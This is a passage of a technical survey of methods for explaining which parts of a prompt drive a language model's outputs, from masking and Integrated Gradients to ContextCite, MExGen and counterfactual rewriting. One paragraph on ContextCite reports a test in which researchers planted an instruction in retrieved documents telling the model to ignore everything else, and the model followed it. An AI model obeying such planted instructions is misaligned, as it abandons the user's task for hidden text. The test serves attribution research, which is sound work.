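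Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues (2024), in *generAItor*, go further and count text as an advantage, because a language model's input and output are both readable and its prediction of one token after another is easy to understand. Their tool shows the model's candidate continuations as a branching tree that anyone who can read can inspect. There is no equivalent for a model whose inputs are columns of sensor readings.

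Readable text may not divide into meaningful parts, but people can notice when an explanation has divided it badly. If an explanation highlights "never" and "fails" as praise, readers will automatically combine them into "never fails". They use their own knowledge of English to make this correction. Researchers are still trying to find out whether language models build the meaning of a sentence from its parts, so the corrected explanation may fit the sentence but misdescribe how the model processed it.

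## What does it mean to take a word out of a text?

Suppose a doctor's note says "No sign of infection was found", and a classifier gives the note a low score for "needs antibiotics". To find out how much "No" contributed to that score, we have to run the classifier on the note without that word. Deleting it leaves "Sign of infection was found", which reports an infection. The new score then shows how the classifier treats the opposite finding, not how it would score the note if "No" carried no information.

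*Explaining by Removing* (2020) calls methods that work this way removal-based explanations. Counterfactual explanations need an altered text too. No altered version of the doctor's sentence is neutral, because each answers a different question:

| Change | Resulting sentence | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "No" | "Sign of infection was found" | What is the output for the remaining words, whatever they now mean? |
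| Mask "No" | "___ sign of infection was found" | What is the output if some word stands there but the model cannot tell which? |
| Put something vague in place of "infection" | "No sign of anything was found" | What difference does it make that the note mentions infection in particular? |
| Replace "No" with its opposite | "A sign of infection was found" | How much depends on whether the finding was negative? |
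| Rewrite the sentence | "The wound was red and hot, and the swab grew bacteria" | What is the output for a patient who has an infection? |

The vague substitute replaces "infection" because "No" has no vague substitute. "A", "some", "little" and "every" all indicate something about whether the doctor found an infection.

### Blanks that carry information

Researchers have not settled on one way to blank out a word. Among papers from August and September 2026, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces the word with the padding token, a filler that software adds to make texts equally long. *XU-RS* (2026) sets the token's embedding to zero but keeps its place in the sequence. *DMDIntel* replaces the word with whitespace, and *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces it with a mask symbol. The latter paper gives the example of masking "green" in "He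 is a green hand" and claims that this removes the word's meaning without giving the model an unnatural input.

Whether a model treats a placeholder as a missing word depends on its training. BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used models that read text, learned by filling in masked words, so they saw the mask symbol throughout training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a text generator that also learned by predicting masked tokens and came to treat the mask as "no information at this position". Models that learn only to predict the next token, as most chatbots do, have no such symbol and never learned to treat zeros or padding as the absence of a word.

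Even if a model was trained to handle masks, it may still have the information that masking was meant to remove, because it can predict the hidden word from the rest of the text. If most of the notes it was trained on say "No sign of infection", it may treat the sentence much the same when "No" is masked. "No" would then get a score near zero, although replacing it with "A" would reverse the output. A low score under masking can mean that a word doesn't matter, or only that the other words make it easy to predict.

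### Broken sentences and loaded substitutes

*Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) lists 17 difficulties in explaining generated text, several of which concern removing words. Deleting "infection" from "No sign of infection was found" leaves "No sign of was found". As with a partly blacked-out photograph, the model's output may change only because the input is unlike anything in its training data. Replacing words with a fixed baseline such as padding adds another problem, because it gives more importance to words whose embeddings are far from the baseline's.

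Substituting a real word keeps the grammar intact but adds a new meaning. One of their examples is "My sister went to the park and saw a", which the model has to continue. Changing "park" to "basement" removes the park and adds a basement, so the change in the prediction reflects both.

Researchers can try to control how much the meaning changes by choosing a substitute according to its distance from the original word in embedding space. They set a maximum distance for a small change or a minimum for a large one. Amara and colleagues call the choice of limit subjective, and it is also unclear which embeddings to use. Distance is a poor guide to meaning. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" often have similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences, so replacing a word with a nearby one can reverse the meaning of a review.

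### Repairing Integrated Gradients for text

When Integrated Gradients explains a picture, the points on its straight line from a black baseline to the input are dimmer versions of the photograph. Between the embedding of "good" and that of the padding token, most points correspond to no word at all. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that gradients at such points are unreliable because the model learned to work only with the embeddings of real tokens. They measure the problem by the average distance from the points on the path to the nearest real word:

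$$\mathrm{WAE}_w=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\min_{v\in V}\operatorname{dist}(w^k,v)$$

Here $w^1,\dots,w^m$ are the points on the path for the word $w$, and $V$ is the set of embeddings of all the words in the vocabulary.

Their method bends the path toward real words. Starting from "good", it picks one of the nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. If any of the neighbour's coordinates fall outside the range between "good" and the baseline, it adjusts them, because the sum of gradients requires every coordinate to move steadily toward the baseline. The adjusted point becomes the next stop on the path, and the search continues from the original neighbour. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) later started instead from evenly spaced points on the straight line and looked for real words near each.

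Sanyal and Ren tested three classifiers on three collections of film reviews. They removed the 20% of words that each method scored highest and measured how far the classifier's probability for its original label fell. For one classifier on short reviews, it fell by 0.248 with the straight path and 0.310 with the bent one, which suggests that the bent path found more influential words. They report that their method did better than its rivals in eight of the nine combinations of classifier and collection.

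The bent path's advantage disappeared when Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, changed the baseline from padding to the mask symbol. For the same classifier and reviews, the straight path scored 0.445 and the bent one 0.384, and the straight path did better on this measure in all nine combinations. The choice of baseline apparently mattered more than whether the path passed near real words.

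Enguehard also identifies another fault. The ordinary method fades all the words at once, so halfway along the path none of the sentence is intact. Sequential Integrated Gradients fades one word at a time and leaves the others as they are:

$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x)=(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_{ij})\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(\bar{x}^i+\alpha(x-\bar{x}^i)\bigr)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th number in the embedding of word $i$, $\bar{x}_{ij}$ is the corresponding number for the mask, and $\bar{x}^i$ is the whole text with only word $i$ masked. The word's score is the sum over $j$, rescaled. The method did better than the ordinary one in most of the tests, and in the case above the fall was 0.473. But it needs a separate path for every word, and scoring 2,000 long reviews took about five days for each of two classifiers.

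Much of that computation seems unnecessary. Enguehard points out that a word's contributions add up to $F(x)-F(\bar{x}^i)$, the change in output when that word alone is masked. This difference is the word's score before rescaling, and two runs of the classifier would give it exactly, without any path. The score therefore doesn't depend on the unreliable points along the path, and the repaired method amounts to masking one word at a time.

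The scores also no longer divide up the output. In the earlier "not good" example, if a masked word counts as a missing one, "not" would get −1.4 and "good" −0.4. These add up to −1.8, although the review's score was −0.6, because both words get the full effect of their interaction. On the other hand, "good" now gets the negative score that it lacked under the Shapley value.

### Letting a model choose the replacements

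*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) explains a language model's next-token prediction. It uses RoBERTa to replace words with others that fit, rather than leaving blanks. In one example, the prompt mentions arriving in Tennessee and ends "I was staying in my favorite city,", and the model continues with "Nashville".

The method starts from random scores. In each round it picks 30% of the prompt's tokens at random, replaces them with RoBERTa's suggestions and records how far the probability of "Nashville" drops. A large drop raises the scores of the replaced tokens and lowers those of the rest. The method stops when replacing the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores still leaves "Nashville" among the model's top three predictions. It needs only the model's probabilities, so it also works on models whose internals are secret.

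Zhao and Shan compared it with seven other methods on six models, the largest with under 7 billion parameters. Averaged by task or by model, it had the best faithfulness scores in 17 of 18 comparisons. They also tried replacing tokens with random words from the vocabulary, which turns the prompt into nonsense. Using RoBERTa's words took between 108 and 364 rounds on average, compared with over 3,000 for random words. But random words scored higher for all six models on the test of how much the prediction changes when important tokens are removed. So fluent replacements saved time but didn't clearly make the explanations more faithful.

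A fluent replacement also has the same weakness as a learned mask. RoBERTa may well fill the gap before "sign of infection was found" with "No". Replacing many tokens at once makes this less likely, but the score still compares a word with what usually stands in its place. This is useful for finding what was unusual about a text, but it can miss a common word that the output depends on. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, add that ReAGent does not account for how earlier generated tokens affect later ones.

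### Which design problems remain

Six of the difficulties that Amara and colleagues list concern the design of test sentences in which a known change should have a known effect:

- The next token must depend on something in the input, which function words often do not.
- Someone must find the decisive words, such as "loving" or "strict" in a sentence about a grandmother.
- There are many kinds of change to choose from, including replacing words, moving them and rephrasing the sentence.
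- Replacements need a principled source.
- A change that adds or moves tokens can alter the explanation directly as well as through the prediction.
- Researchers have to choose between measuring the effect on the changed words and measuring it on the whole explanation.

Later work has made most progress on replacements. The text generator with a learned mask has a baseline that it can process, but many models are trained without such a mask. Separating grammar from meaning, another item on the list of 17, may have no general solution. For example, changing "saw their friends" to "saw them" alters the grammar but also removes the information that the people were friends. Amara and colleagues recommend drawing a causal graph, a diagram of what affects what, to trace the side effects of a change. Researchers who rewrite whole texts have taken up this idea.

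### Changing one concept and nothing else

A restaurant review reads "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." How much did the service affect a model's star rating? No single word stands for service, so Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, had ChatGPT rewrite the review with good service and everything else unchanged. The rewritten review ended "and friendly waiter". If $x$ is the original review, $\tilde{x}$ is the rewritten one, and $f$ is the model's rating, the estimated effect of the service is $f(\tilde{x})-f(x)$.

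They tested this on reviews that people had altered by hand. Across five models, the average error compared with the human versions was 0.30 when ChatGPT was given a few examples first, and 0.28 for a small model trained on human edits. They also tried *matching*, which means finding an existing review that resembles the original but describes different service. Their best matching method had an error of 0.52, compared with 0.66 for picking such a review at random, but matching was up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting.

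Gat and colleagues also propose a minimum requirement for explanations, *order-faithfulness*. If an explanation method $S$ ranks one change of concept above another, the first change must really have the larger effect on the model, and vice versa:

$$S(C_1)>S(C_2)\iff \mathrm{CaCE}(C_1)>\mathrm{CaCE}(C_2)$$

The causal concept effect (CaCE) is the average change in the model's output when the concept changes. If gender has a larger effect than experience on a hiring model's output, an explanation that ranks experience above gender fails the test, even if its other scores are accurate.

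They prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always meet this requirement, while methods that use only observed data can fail it. For any such observational method, they construct a case in which a hidden common cause reverses the true order of two effects without changing the texts, so the explanation stays the same. The guarantee for approximate counterfactuals assumes that the model's expected output is the same for the rewritten text as for a true counterfactual, which may not hold for a real rewrite.

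Rewrites often change more than they should. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied reward models, which score chatbot answers during training. It used GPT-4o to reverse the sentiment of texts. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors as well, so a higher reward might be due to the better spelling. It could also change too little. In one film review, it turned "worst movie" into "best movie" but kept the sentence about giving the film "a 2 instead of a 1".

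Their remedy is to rewrite each text twice. They turn a negative review into a positive one, turn that back into a negative one, and compare the two rewrites instead of comparing either with the original. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so the effect of spelling cancels out. They prove that the average effect estimated this way is correct if the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction and if the reward is a sum in which those side effects don't interact with the concept. Neither condition can be assumed to hold. For example, making an answer more helpful will often make it longer, and making it less helpful will often shorten it, so the effect of length would remain.

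### When concepts change together

Some side effects of removing a concept belong in the counterfactual. Gat and colleagues describe a patient who reports a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste to an online doctor. A bad cough can cause a sore throat. A rewrite that removes the cough should keep the sore throat if the doctor wants to know the cough's direct effect on the model's diagnosis, but may have to remove it if the doctor wants the total effect. The rewrite should keep the loss of taste either way, because it comes from the same disease as the cough and not from the cough itself. The text doesn't contain these causal relations, so somebody has to supply a causal graph.

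*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) presents three collections of texts whose graph is known because the researchers wrote it. In one, a program draws an applicant's gender, education, work experience and other attributes according to fixed equations, and GPT-4o turns them into a personal statement. To make a counterfactual, the program changes one attribute, recalculates everything that depends on it, and has GPT-4o write a new statement with the same background details and outline. Changing the applicant's gender can therefore also change their education.

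Rewriting did badly against these references. Toker and colleagues compared pairs of concept changes and counted how often each method ranked their effects correctly. Rewriting by a language model scored 0.49, about the same as guessing, while the best of the matching methods scored 0.74. They attribute the earlier success of rewriting to a habit that people and language models share, making the smallest edit that changes the concept, so the 2023 test had measured how well ChatGPT imitates human editors.

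That explanation is convincing, but the new test favours matching. The candidate texts come from the same program as the references, so they already contain its links between attributes, while a model that rewrites a statement has to infer them. The references are also recalculated versions, which suit only one of two reasonable questions. They suit an employer who wants to know how the model treats women and men, with the differences in education and experience that usually accompany gender. A rejected applicant may instead ask whether the same statement would have succeeded with a man's name on it, and the right counterfactual for that is the smallest edit.

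## What is there to explain when the output is a text instead of a label?

The counterfactual methods subtract one output from another. This works for a hiring model, which returns one score for the applicant's statement and another for the rewritten version. If a chatbot instead writes a letter to the applicant for each version, the letters can't be subtracted directly, so somebody has to decide which number to take from each.

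Language models do compute numbers, but they compute them token by token. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid x)=p(y_1\mid x)\times p(y_2\mid x,y_1)\times\cdots\times p(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

In every factor after the first, the tokens listed after $x$ are the generated prefix. Each token is an output in one factor, to the left of the bar, and then an input in all the later factors, whereas a classifier's label never becomes an input.

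Suppose the tenant pasted the lease into the chat, including the clause that tenants are not liable for normal wear. The model gives "No" a probability of 0.7 and, after "No", gives the rest of the sentence, "scuffs are normal wear", a probability of 0.5. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.35. Suppose that without the clause the two probabilities are 0.35 and 0.4, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.14. The clause made the answer 2.5 times as probable. It doubled the probability of "No" but raised that of the remaining words by only a quarter. Anyone who explained just the words "normal wear" would conclude that the clause had little effect, because by then the model had already written "No".

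The probability of an answer also depends on its wording. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". The two sentences make the same medical recommendation, but a model will generally give them different probabilities.

### The Attribution Contract

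An attribution for generated text has no fixed meaning until somebody states which question it answers, as Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues. The proposed remedy is to publish five choices along with the scores, whose initials spell SCOPE:

- **Score:** the number that the method explains, such as a token's probability or its logarithm.
- **Conditioning:** what the analyst holds fixed. A fixed token stays in the model's input at its actual value, but the method does not vary it and gives it no credit.
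- **Output:** the token, passage or whole answer to explain.
- **Process:** how the model generates text, for example from left to right.
- **Eligible features:** the parts that can receive credit, such as the prompt alone or the prompt and the generated prefix.

Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The same method, Integrated Gradients, gives different explanations of the translation in three settings:

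| Setting | Output | Held fixed | Eligible features | What the scores show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | "noir" | Nothing | Prompt and prefix | Most credit goes to "Le chien est" |
| Prompt-conditioned | "noir" | "Le chien est" | Prompt | Most credit goes to "black" |
| Span-level | "Le chien est noir" | The French sentence | Prompt | The prompt's influence on all the French words together |

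An explanation that credits "Le chien est" correctly identifies what helped the model predict the next token, since a French sentence that begins this way is likely to continue with an adjective. But it doesn't explain why the model wrote that the dog is black rather than brown.

Nguyen uses the term *self-attribution fallacy* for the mistake of concluding that the prompt did not matter because most of the credit falls on the generated prefix. Suppose a model's summary of a document includes a fact that the document does not contain. A developer runs an attribution method on the invented word and lets both the document and the unfinished summary receive credit. Most of the credit goes to the words just before the invented one, and little goes to the document. The developer may infer that the document played no part and try to change how the model chooses its next token. But the scores show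 only that the preceding words made the invented one likely. To find out whether a passage in the document misled the model, the developer has to hold the unfinished summary fixed and let only the document receive credit. If a passage did mislead the model, the remedy might be to rewrite it.

Holding the prefix fixed does not fully solve the problem. As Nguyen notes, the scores then add up to the prompt's contribution given the prefix, which is only part of its influence. If the model misread the document three sentences earlier and the invented word follows from that misreading, the document will still get a low score. The lease clause also scored low because it affected the answer mainly through the word "No".

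### How much the choices change the scores

Nguyen tested the framework on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open language model, using 120 questions from a public collection and answers of at most 16 tokens. In the local next-token setting, 29% of the attribution went to the generated prefix, 25% to the question, and 10% to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. The other 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the one that marks the start of the input, which tends to receive attribution although it carries no content.

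These scores therefore give more weight to the model's own words than to the question, and would mislead a reader who took them for an explanation in terms of the prompt. The prefix's share is presumably larger in ordinary chatbot replies, which are much longer than 16 tokens.

Nguyen then changed one element at a time and compared how the method ranked the prompt's tokens. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. A token's *logit* is the raw score the model computes for it before converting all the scores into probabilities.

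| What changed | Rank correlation | Share of the top five tokens in common |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix held fixed instead of eligible | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Logit or probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Logit or log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Log-probability or probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The last row is surprising, because a token with a higher probability always has a higher log-probability too. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability itself, so at any single input the two gradients rank the prompt's tokens identically. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path, and the generated token's probability changes along the way. Explaining the probability therefore gives more weight to the stretches of the path where that token is likely. Switching between the two quantities replaces more than half of the top five tokens, though hardly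 anyone who asks why a chatbot wrote a word has a view on which to use.

Whether the scores added up to the change in output (completeness) also depended on what Nguyen held fixed. In OLMoE, a *mixture-of-experts* model, many layers consist of alternative blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. As the input fades toward the baseline, the router switches experts and the output jumps. A jump has no gradient, so a sum of gradients misses it. On 60 of the questions, the median gap between the scores and the true change was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so extra computation did not reliably help. When Nguyen made the router keep the experts it had chosen for the real input, the gap fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. Sundararajan and colleagues had expected 20 to 300 steps to bring the gap to within about 5%.

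Scores that fail to add up can still rank tokens usefully. When Nguyen deleted tokens in order of their scores, the model's output for the target token fell faster than with random orders in 91% of cases. When Nguyen added tokens back in that order, the scores did better than random orders in 78% of cases. The size of the completeness failure was only weakly correlated with how well the ranking did on these tests (−0.26 and −0.22). Random orders are a weak baseline, but the results suggest that completeness is a poor guide to how good a ranking is.

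All these numbers come from one attribution method, tested on short factual answers and mainly two models, so they may not apply to a large chatbot's page-long reply. The argument for stating which question an explanation answers does not depend on them, because it follows from the fact that each token a model generates becomes part of its input. But the framework does not specify which question to ask.

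### Turning an answer into a number

Many companies let customers see a chatbot's text but not its probabilities. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a method that works with or without those probabilities. It uses *scalarizers*, functions that turn a text output into a single number, which LIME or the Shapley value can then explain.

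If the probabilities are available, the scalarizer is the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens:

$$S(x')=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x',\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x'$ is an altered prompt, $y$ is the model's answer to the original prompt, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of that answer before token $t$. The model only computes how likely the original answer would have been under the altered prompt, without generating a new answer.

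If only text is available, the model has to generate a new answer to the altered prompt, and the scalarizer measures how closely the new answer resembles the old one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several measures. One compares the embeddings of the two whole answers, while BERTScore matches the answers token by token. BARTScore is the probability that a separate language model would produce the old answer from the new one. Another measure is based on whether each answer logically follows from the other.

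In their illustration, a short text describes Beyoncé as a singer and adds that she was "born and raised in Houston". Asked where she was born, the model answers "She was born and raised in Houston." Without the sentence about Houston, it answers "Not in the context", which scores 0.01 for resemblance to the original answer. If the text loses only the words "and raised", the answer becomes "She was born in Houston", which scores only 0.4 even though it still names the right city. The credit that "and raised" receives for this drop would mislead a user who cares only about the city.

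The choice of scalarizer matters about as much as the choices in Nguyen's experiment. When a small model summarized news articles, the text-based scalarizers ranked the parts of each article similarly to one another (correlations of 0.68 to 0.95) but less similarly to the log-probability (0.43 to 0.58). Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend the log-probability where it is available, because its rankings performed well whichever scalarizer they used to measure the effect of deletions. BERTScore was the closest substitute.

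### From sentences to phrases

A news article can contain hundreds of phrases, and testing combinations of all of them would take too many runs of the model. MExGen therefore scores whole sentences first, splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, and then scores the resulting mix of long and short units. For summaries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues split either up to three sentences or the top quarter of sentences, depending on the model. For questions about a single paragraph, they split only the top sentence, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does the same with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

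The scores come from one of three procedures. Leave-one-out drops one unit at a time and records how far the scalarizer's output falls. C-LIME is a version of LIME that drops at most two or three units at once, so the altered texts stay close to the original. L-SHAP approximates the Shapley value by dropping a unit only in combination with its neighbours.

This search can miss the importance of a fact that an article states twice. Dropping either sentence leaves the summary unchanged, so leave-one-out gives both a score near zero, just as neither the rain nor the car passes Hume's test for why the walker is wet. MExGen may then never split either sentence into smaller parts. The risk is greatest for the larger models in the study, because leave-one-out was the only sentence-level procedure used for them.

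Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, an existing tool that approximates Shapley values for stretches of text. They gradually removed the highest-scoring fifth of each text and measured how far the output moved from the original answer. MExGen did better in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, although PartitionSHAP was allowed at least as many runs. The largest gap was 57.0 against 38.5, for Llama-3-8B on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In the one combination where MExGen did worse, the gap was small (32.1 against 33.2). Leave-one-out did almost as well as the two more elaborate procedures, so much of the advantage probably comes from dividing the text into sensible units.

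Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed explanations of ten summaries to 88 machine learning practitioners at a technology company. Of these participants, 57% thought the explanations based on BERTScore better showed how the model had produced the summary, while 35% chose those based on the log-probability. The participants could not observe what the model had done, so their votes measure plausibility, which the paper lists among its limitations. The researchers therefore seem too generous when they take the result as a sign that having only the text may sometimes be no disadvantage.

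An alternative that takes less computation is to ask the model which parts of the article it used. In a further test, two models received the article, divided into numbered units, along with their own summary of it, and had to list the most important units in order. MExGen's rankings did better on the deletion test, but the margin varied widely. For Granite-3.3, a model with 8 billion parameters, MExGen scored 19.0 on one dataset and the model's own ranking scored 9.5, with the log-probability as scalarizer. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3, MExGen scored 14.1 on another dataset and the model's own ranking scored 13.5, with a text-based scalarizer, and leave-one-out only tied with the model. Since DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024, the newest models may well have closed this gap.

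### Predicting what happens when sentences disappear

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a single level of units, normally sentences, and far fewer runs. It is designed for the common case where a chatbot answers a question from documents it has retrieved. Some chatbots cite passages that support a statement, while ContextCite looks for the passages that caused the model to make it. These can differ. If the model misread a sentence, that sentence caused the resulting statement even though no passage supports it.

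The method deletes a random selection of sentences, about half of them on average, and computes the probability $f$ of the original answer from those that remain. After repeating this a few dozen times, it fits a *surrogate model*, a simple formula that predicts the result of any deletion:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}\approx b+\sum_{j}w_j v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight $w_j$ is the sentence's attribution score. The left side is a probability rescaled so that it can take any value, because a weighted sum, unlike a probability, can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

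In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the documents contained 98 sentences and ContextCite used only 32 runs. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 results, so ContextCite uses LASSO, which penalizes large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that this works because an answer often depends on only a few of the available sources. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for nearly the whole effect, and the effect of deleting both was about equal to the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone.

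Deleting half the text at a time gives the model an input far from the original, but it helps when the text repeats a fact. Suppose either of two sentences is enough for the answer. The answer becomes improbable only when both are missing, which happens in a quarter of the random deletions. The best-fitting sum gives each sentence half the effect (slightly less with LASSO's penalty), whereas leave-one-out gives both zero. The sum still cannot show that the sentences are interchangeable, because it has no term for their interaction.

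Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs, it matched or outperformed leave-one-out and methods based on gradients, similarity of meaning and *attention* (the weights with which a model draws on earlier tokens). The attention method did nearly as well as ContextCite for one model but badly for the other.

In their most convincing test, they hid an instruction in the documents, such as one telling the model to ignore everything else, and kept the cases in which the model followed it, so they knew the right answer. ContextCite ranked the planted instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A model also judged the accuracy of its own answers better when it was given only the top-ranked sentences again than when it was given everything again.

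ContextCite can also explain a single sentence from the middle of an answer. It holds the earlier part of the answer fixed, so it misses any influence the context had on the sentence through that earlier text.

### Following influence through the answer

This indirect influence matters most when a model reasons step by step before it gives its answer. Suppose a problem says, "Ann has three boxes. Each box holds four pens. She gives away five pens." The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 5 = 7". The 7 depends on all three facts, but in the second step the model takes the 12 from the first step. An attribution that holds the first step fixed will therefore credit mainly the sentence about giving pens away.

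Walker and Ewetz address this with CAGE, which builds a graph of influence among sentences. It uses an existing attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends directly on every earlier sentence, whether in the prompt or in the answer. Negative scores become zero, and the rest are rescaled so that each generated sentence has incoming influences that sum to 1. Suppose the first step depends equally on the boxes and the pens per box (0.5 each), and the second depends on the first step (0.6) and on the pens given away (0.4). Multiplying along the paths gives the boxes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the pens per box 0.3 and the pens given away 0.4. If $A$ is the table of direct influences and $I$ is the identity matrix, the total influence is

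$$Y=A(I-A)^{-1}=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots$$

$A$ contains the direct influences, $A^2$ contains those that pass through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The sum ends after finitely many terms because a sentence can influence only later sentences.

Walker and Ewetz combined CAGE with five attribution methods and tested it on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences, they measured the proportion of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved this figure in 17 of 20 comparisons and by 40% on average, but the best result was only 0.64 out of 1. The measure also favours methods that spread credit evenly. In the pens example, CAGE would score 1, while a method that credited only the pens given away would score 0 even though it had found a relevant sentence. The deletion tests are better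 evidence, and CAGE did better in all 120 of those comparisons, with average gains of 11 to 16%.

CAGE's rules also exclude some explanations. A sentence that made the answer less likely can't get a negative score. Walker and Ewetz tried to keep negative scores, but the totals grew out of control and switched signs as they passed through the graph. And because the influences on each sentence must sum to 1, all the credit ends up in the prompt. If a model answers from what it learned in training, ContextCite can show this by giving every source a weight near zero, but CAGE still divides the full credit among the prompt's sentences.

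### What the explanations cost

The compute these methods need depends mainly on how often they run the model. The table uses an example article of 98 sentences with four phrases each, and an answer of five sentences and 100 tokens.

| Method | Number of runs | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own ranking | One | 1 |
| ContextCite | Chosen in advance | 32 to 256 |
| Leave-one-out | One per sentence | 98 |
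| CAGE with sentence deletion | One per sentence of the article and of the earlier answer | 102 |
| MExGen, as used for larger models | One per sentence, then one per phrase | 490 |
| LIME with default settings | Thousands, whatever the length | Thousands |
| CAGE with Integrated Gradients | 20 per generated token | 2,000 |
| Exact Shapley values for sentences | One per combination | About 3 × 10²⁹ |

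Some runs take more computation than others. Computing the probability of an existing answer takes a single pass over the text. A text-based scalarizer needs a new answer each time, which the model has to write token by token, and Integrated Gradients needs the derivatives as well as the output. ContextCite can also reuse its runs. Each one yields the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, so 32 runs are enough to explain every statement in it separately. However, ContextCite needs so few runs only when few sentences in the context are important, and an answer that draws on dozens of them would need more runs.

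*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the compute that leave-one-out needs for long texts. It scores the text hierarchically, much as MExGen does, or runs a smaller model in place of the one under study. The smaller the substitute, the less its scores agree with the original model's.

More principled ways of removing a word can cost far more. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the probability of the answer with its average over all the tokens that could have stood in the same place:

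$$A_\mu=\log\frac{p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})}{p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt with token }\mu\text{ unknown})}$$

The average weights each token by the probability the model assigns it in that position. This avoids an arbitrary blank or substitute, but the formula requires computing the answer's probability with every token in the vocabulary, typically tens of thousands, placed at each position in the prompt. Like learned masks, it also gives predictable words low scores.

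### Models that do not write from left to right

*Diffusion language models* generate a text by refining all of it in stages. One common type starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over several rounds, in no fixed order. These models have no next token to explain, and the probability of the final text does not split into one factor per stage.

Nguyen distinguishes three questions about such a model, using the prompt "The capital of France is" and the answer "Paris". The first is what explains a half-finished version of the text, given the prompt and the earlier versions. The second is at which stage Paris, and not another capital, became the answer, so the explanation assigns credit to the stages themselves. The third, which can be asked of any other model too, is which words of the prompt led to "Paris". To measure the importance of a stage, an analyst has to disturb it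 and run the rest of the process to the end, so each test takes much more computation than a single pass over a finished answer.

A diffusion model was easier to explain in one respect. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to Steerling-8B, which records the order in which it fills positions, so the method can replay that order instead of letting it change along the path. The gap in completeness generally shrank as the number of steps increased, reaching 13% at 2,048 steps in one version of the model, whereas in OLMoE it had moved up and down. But the models also differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison cannot show that the way they generate text caused the difference.

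## How can an answer be explained if the chatbot might answer differently next time?

Suppose the chatbot tells the tenant, "Yes, the landlord may keep part of the deposit." To find out why, the tenant deletes a sentence about the age of the floor and asks again, and the new answer begins with "No". Asking the original question again would probably have produced "No" too, because the model gave "No" a probability of 0.7 and "Yes" only 0.04 for that question. The change is therefore weak evidence that the deleted sentence caused the "Yes".

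A classifier normally returns the same label for the same input, so if the label changes after the input is edited, the edit caused the change. When a chatbot gives a new answer after an edit, the difference may be due more to the random sampling of tokens than to the edit.

The *temperature* setting controls how strongly the random draw favours the most probable tokens. If an operator sets it to zero, the model picks the most probable token at every step and gives nearly the same answer every time. But that answer would begin with "No", so it wouldn't explain the "Yes" the tenant is asking about.

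The tenant might want to know why the prompt leads to a "Yes" as often as it does, which is a question about the distribution of possible answers. Or the tenant might want to know whether this particular answer would still have been "Yes" if the prompt had been different but the random draws had come out the same way.

### Explaining the distribution of answers

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, take up the question about the distribution. A *prompt-counterfactual explanation* is a minimal set of parts of the prompt whose removal would bring some characteristic of the outputs, such as toxicity, below a chosen threshold. They list four obstacles to using counterfactual explanations on generated text, and find a way around each:

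- A text is not a single decision or number. They place a classifier after the text generator and treat the two as one system, whose output is the classifier's score. Like a scalarizer, this turns a text into a number, but the number measures a property that somebody cares about instead of resemblance to an earlier answer.
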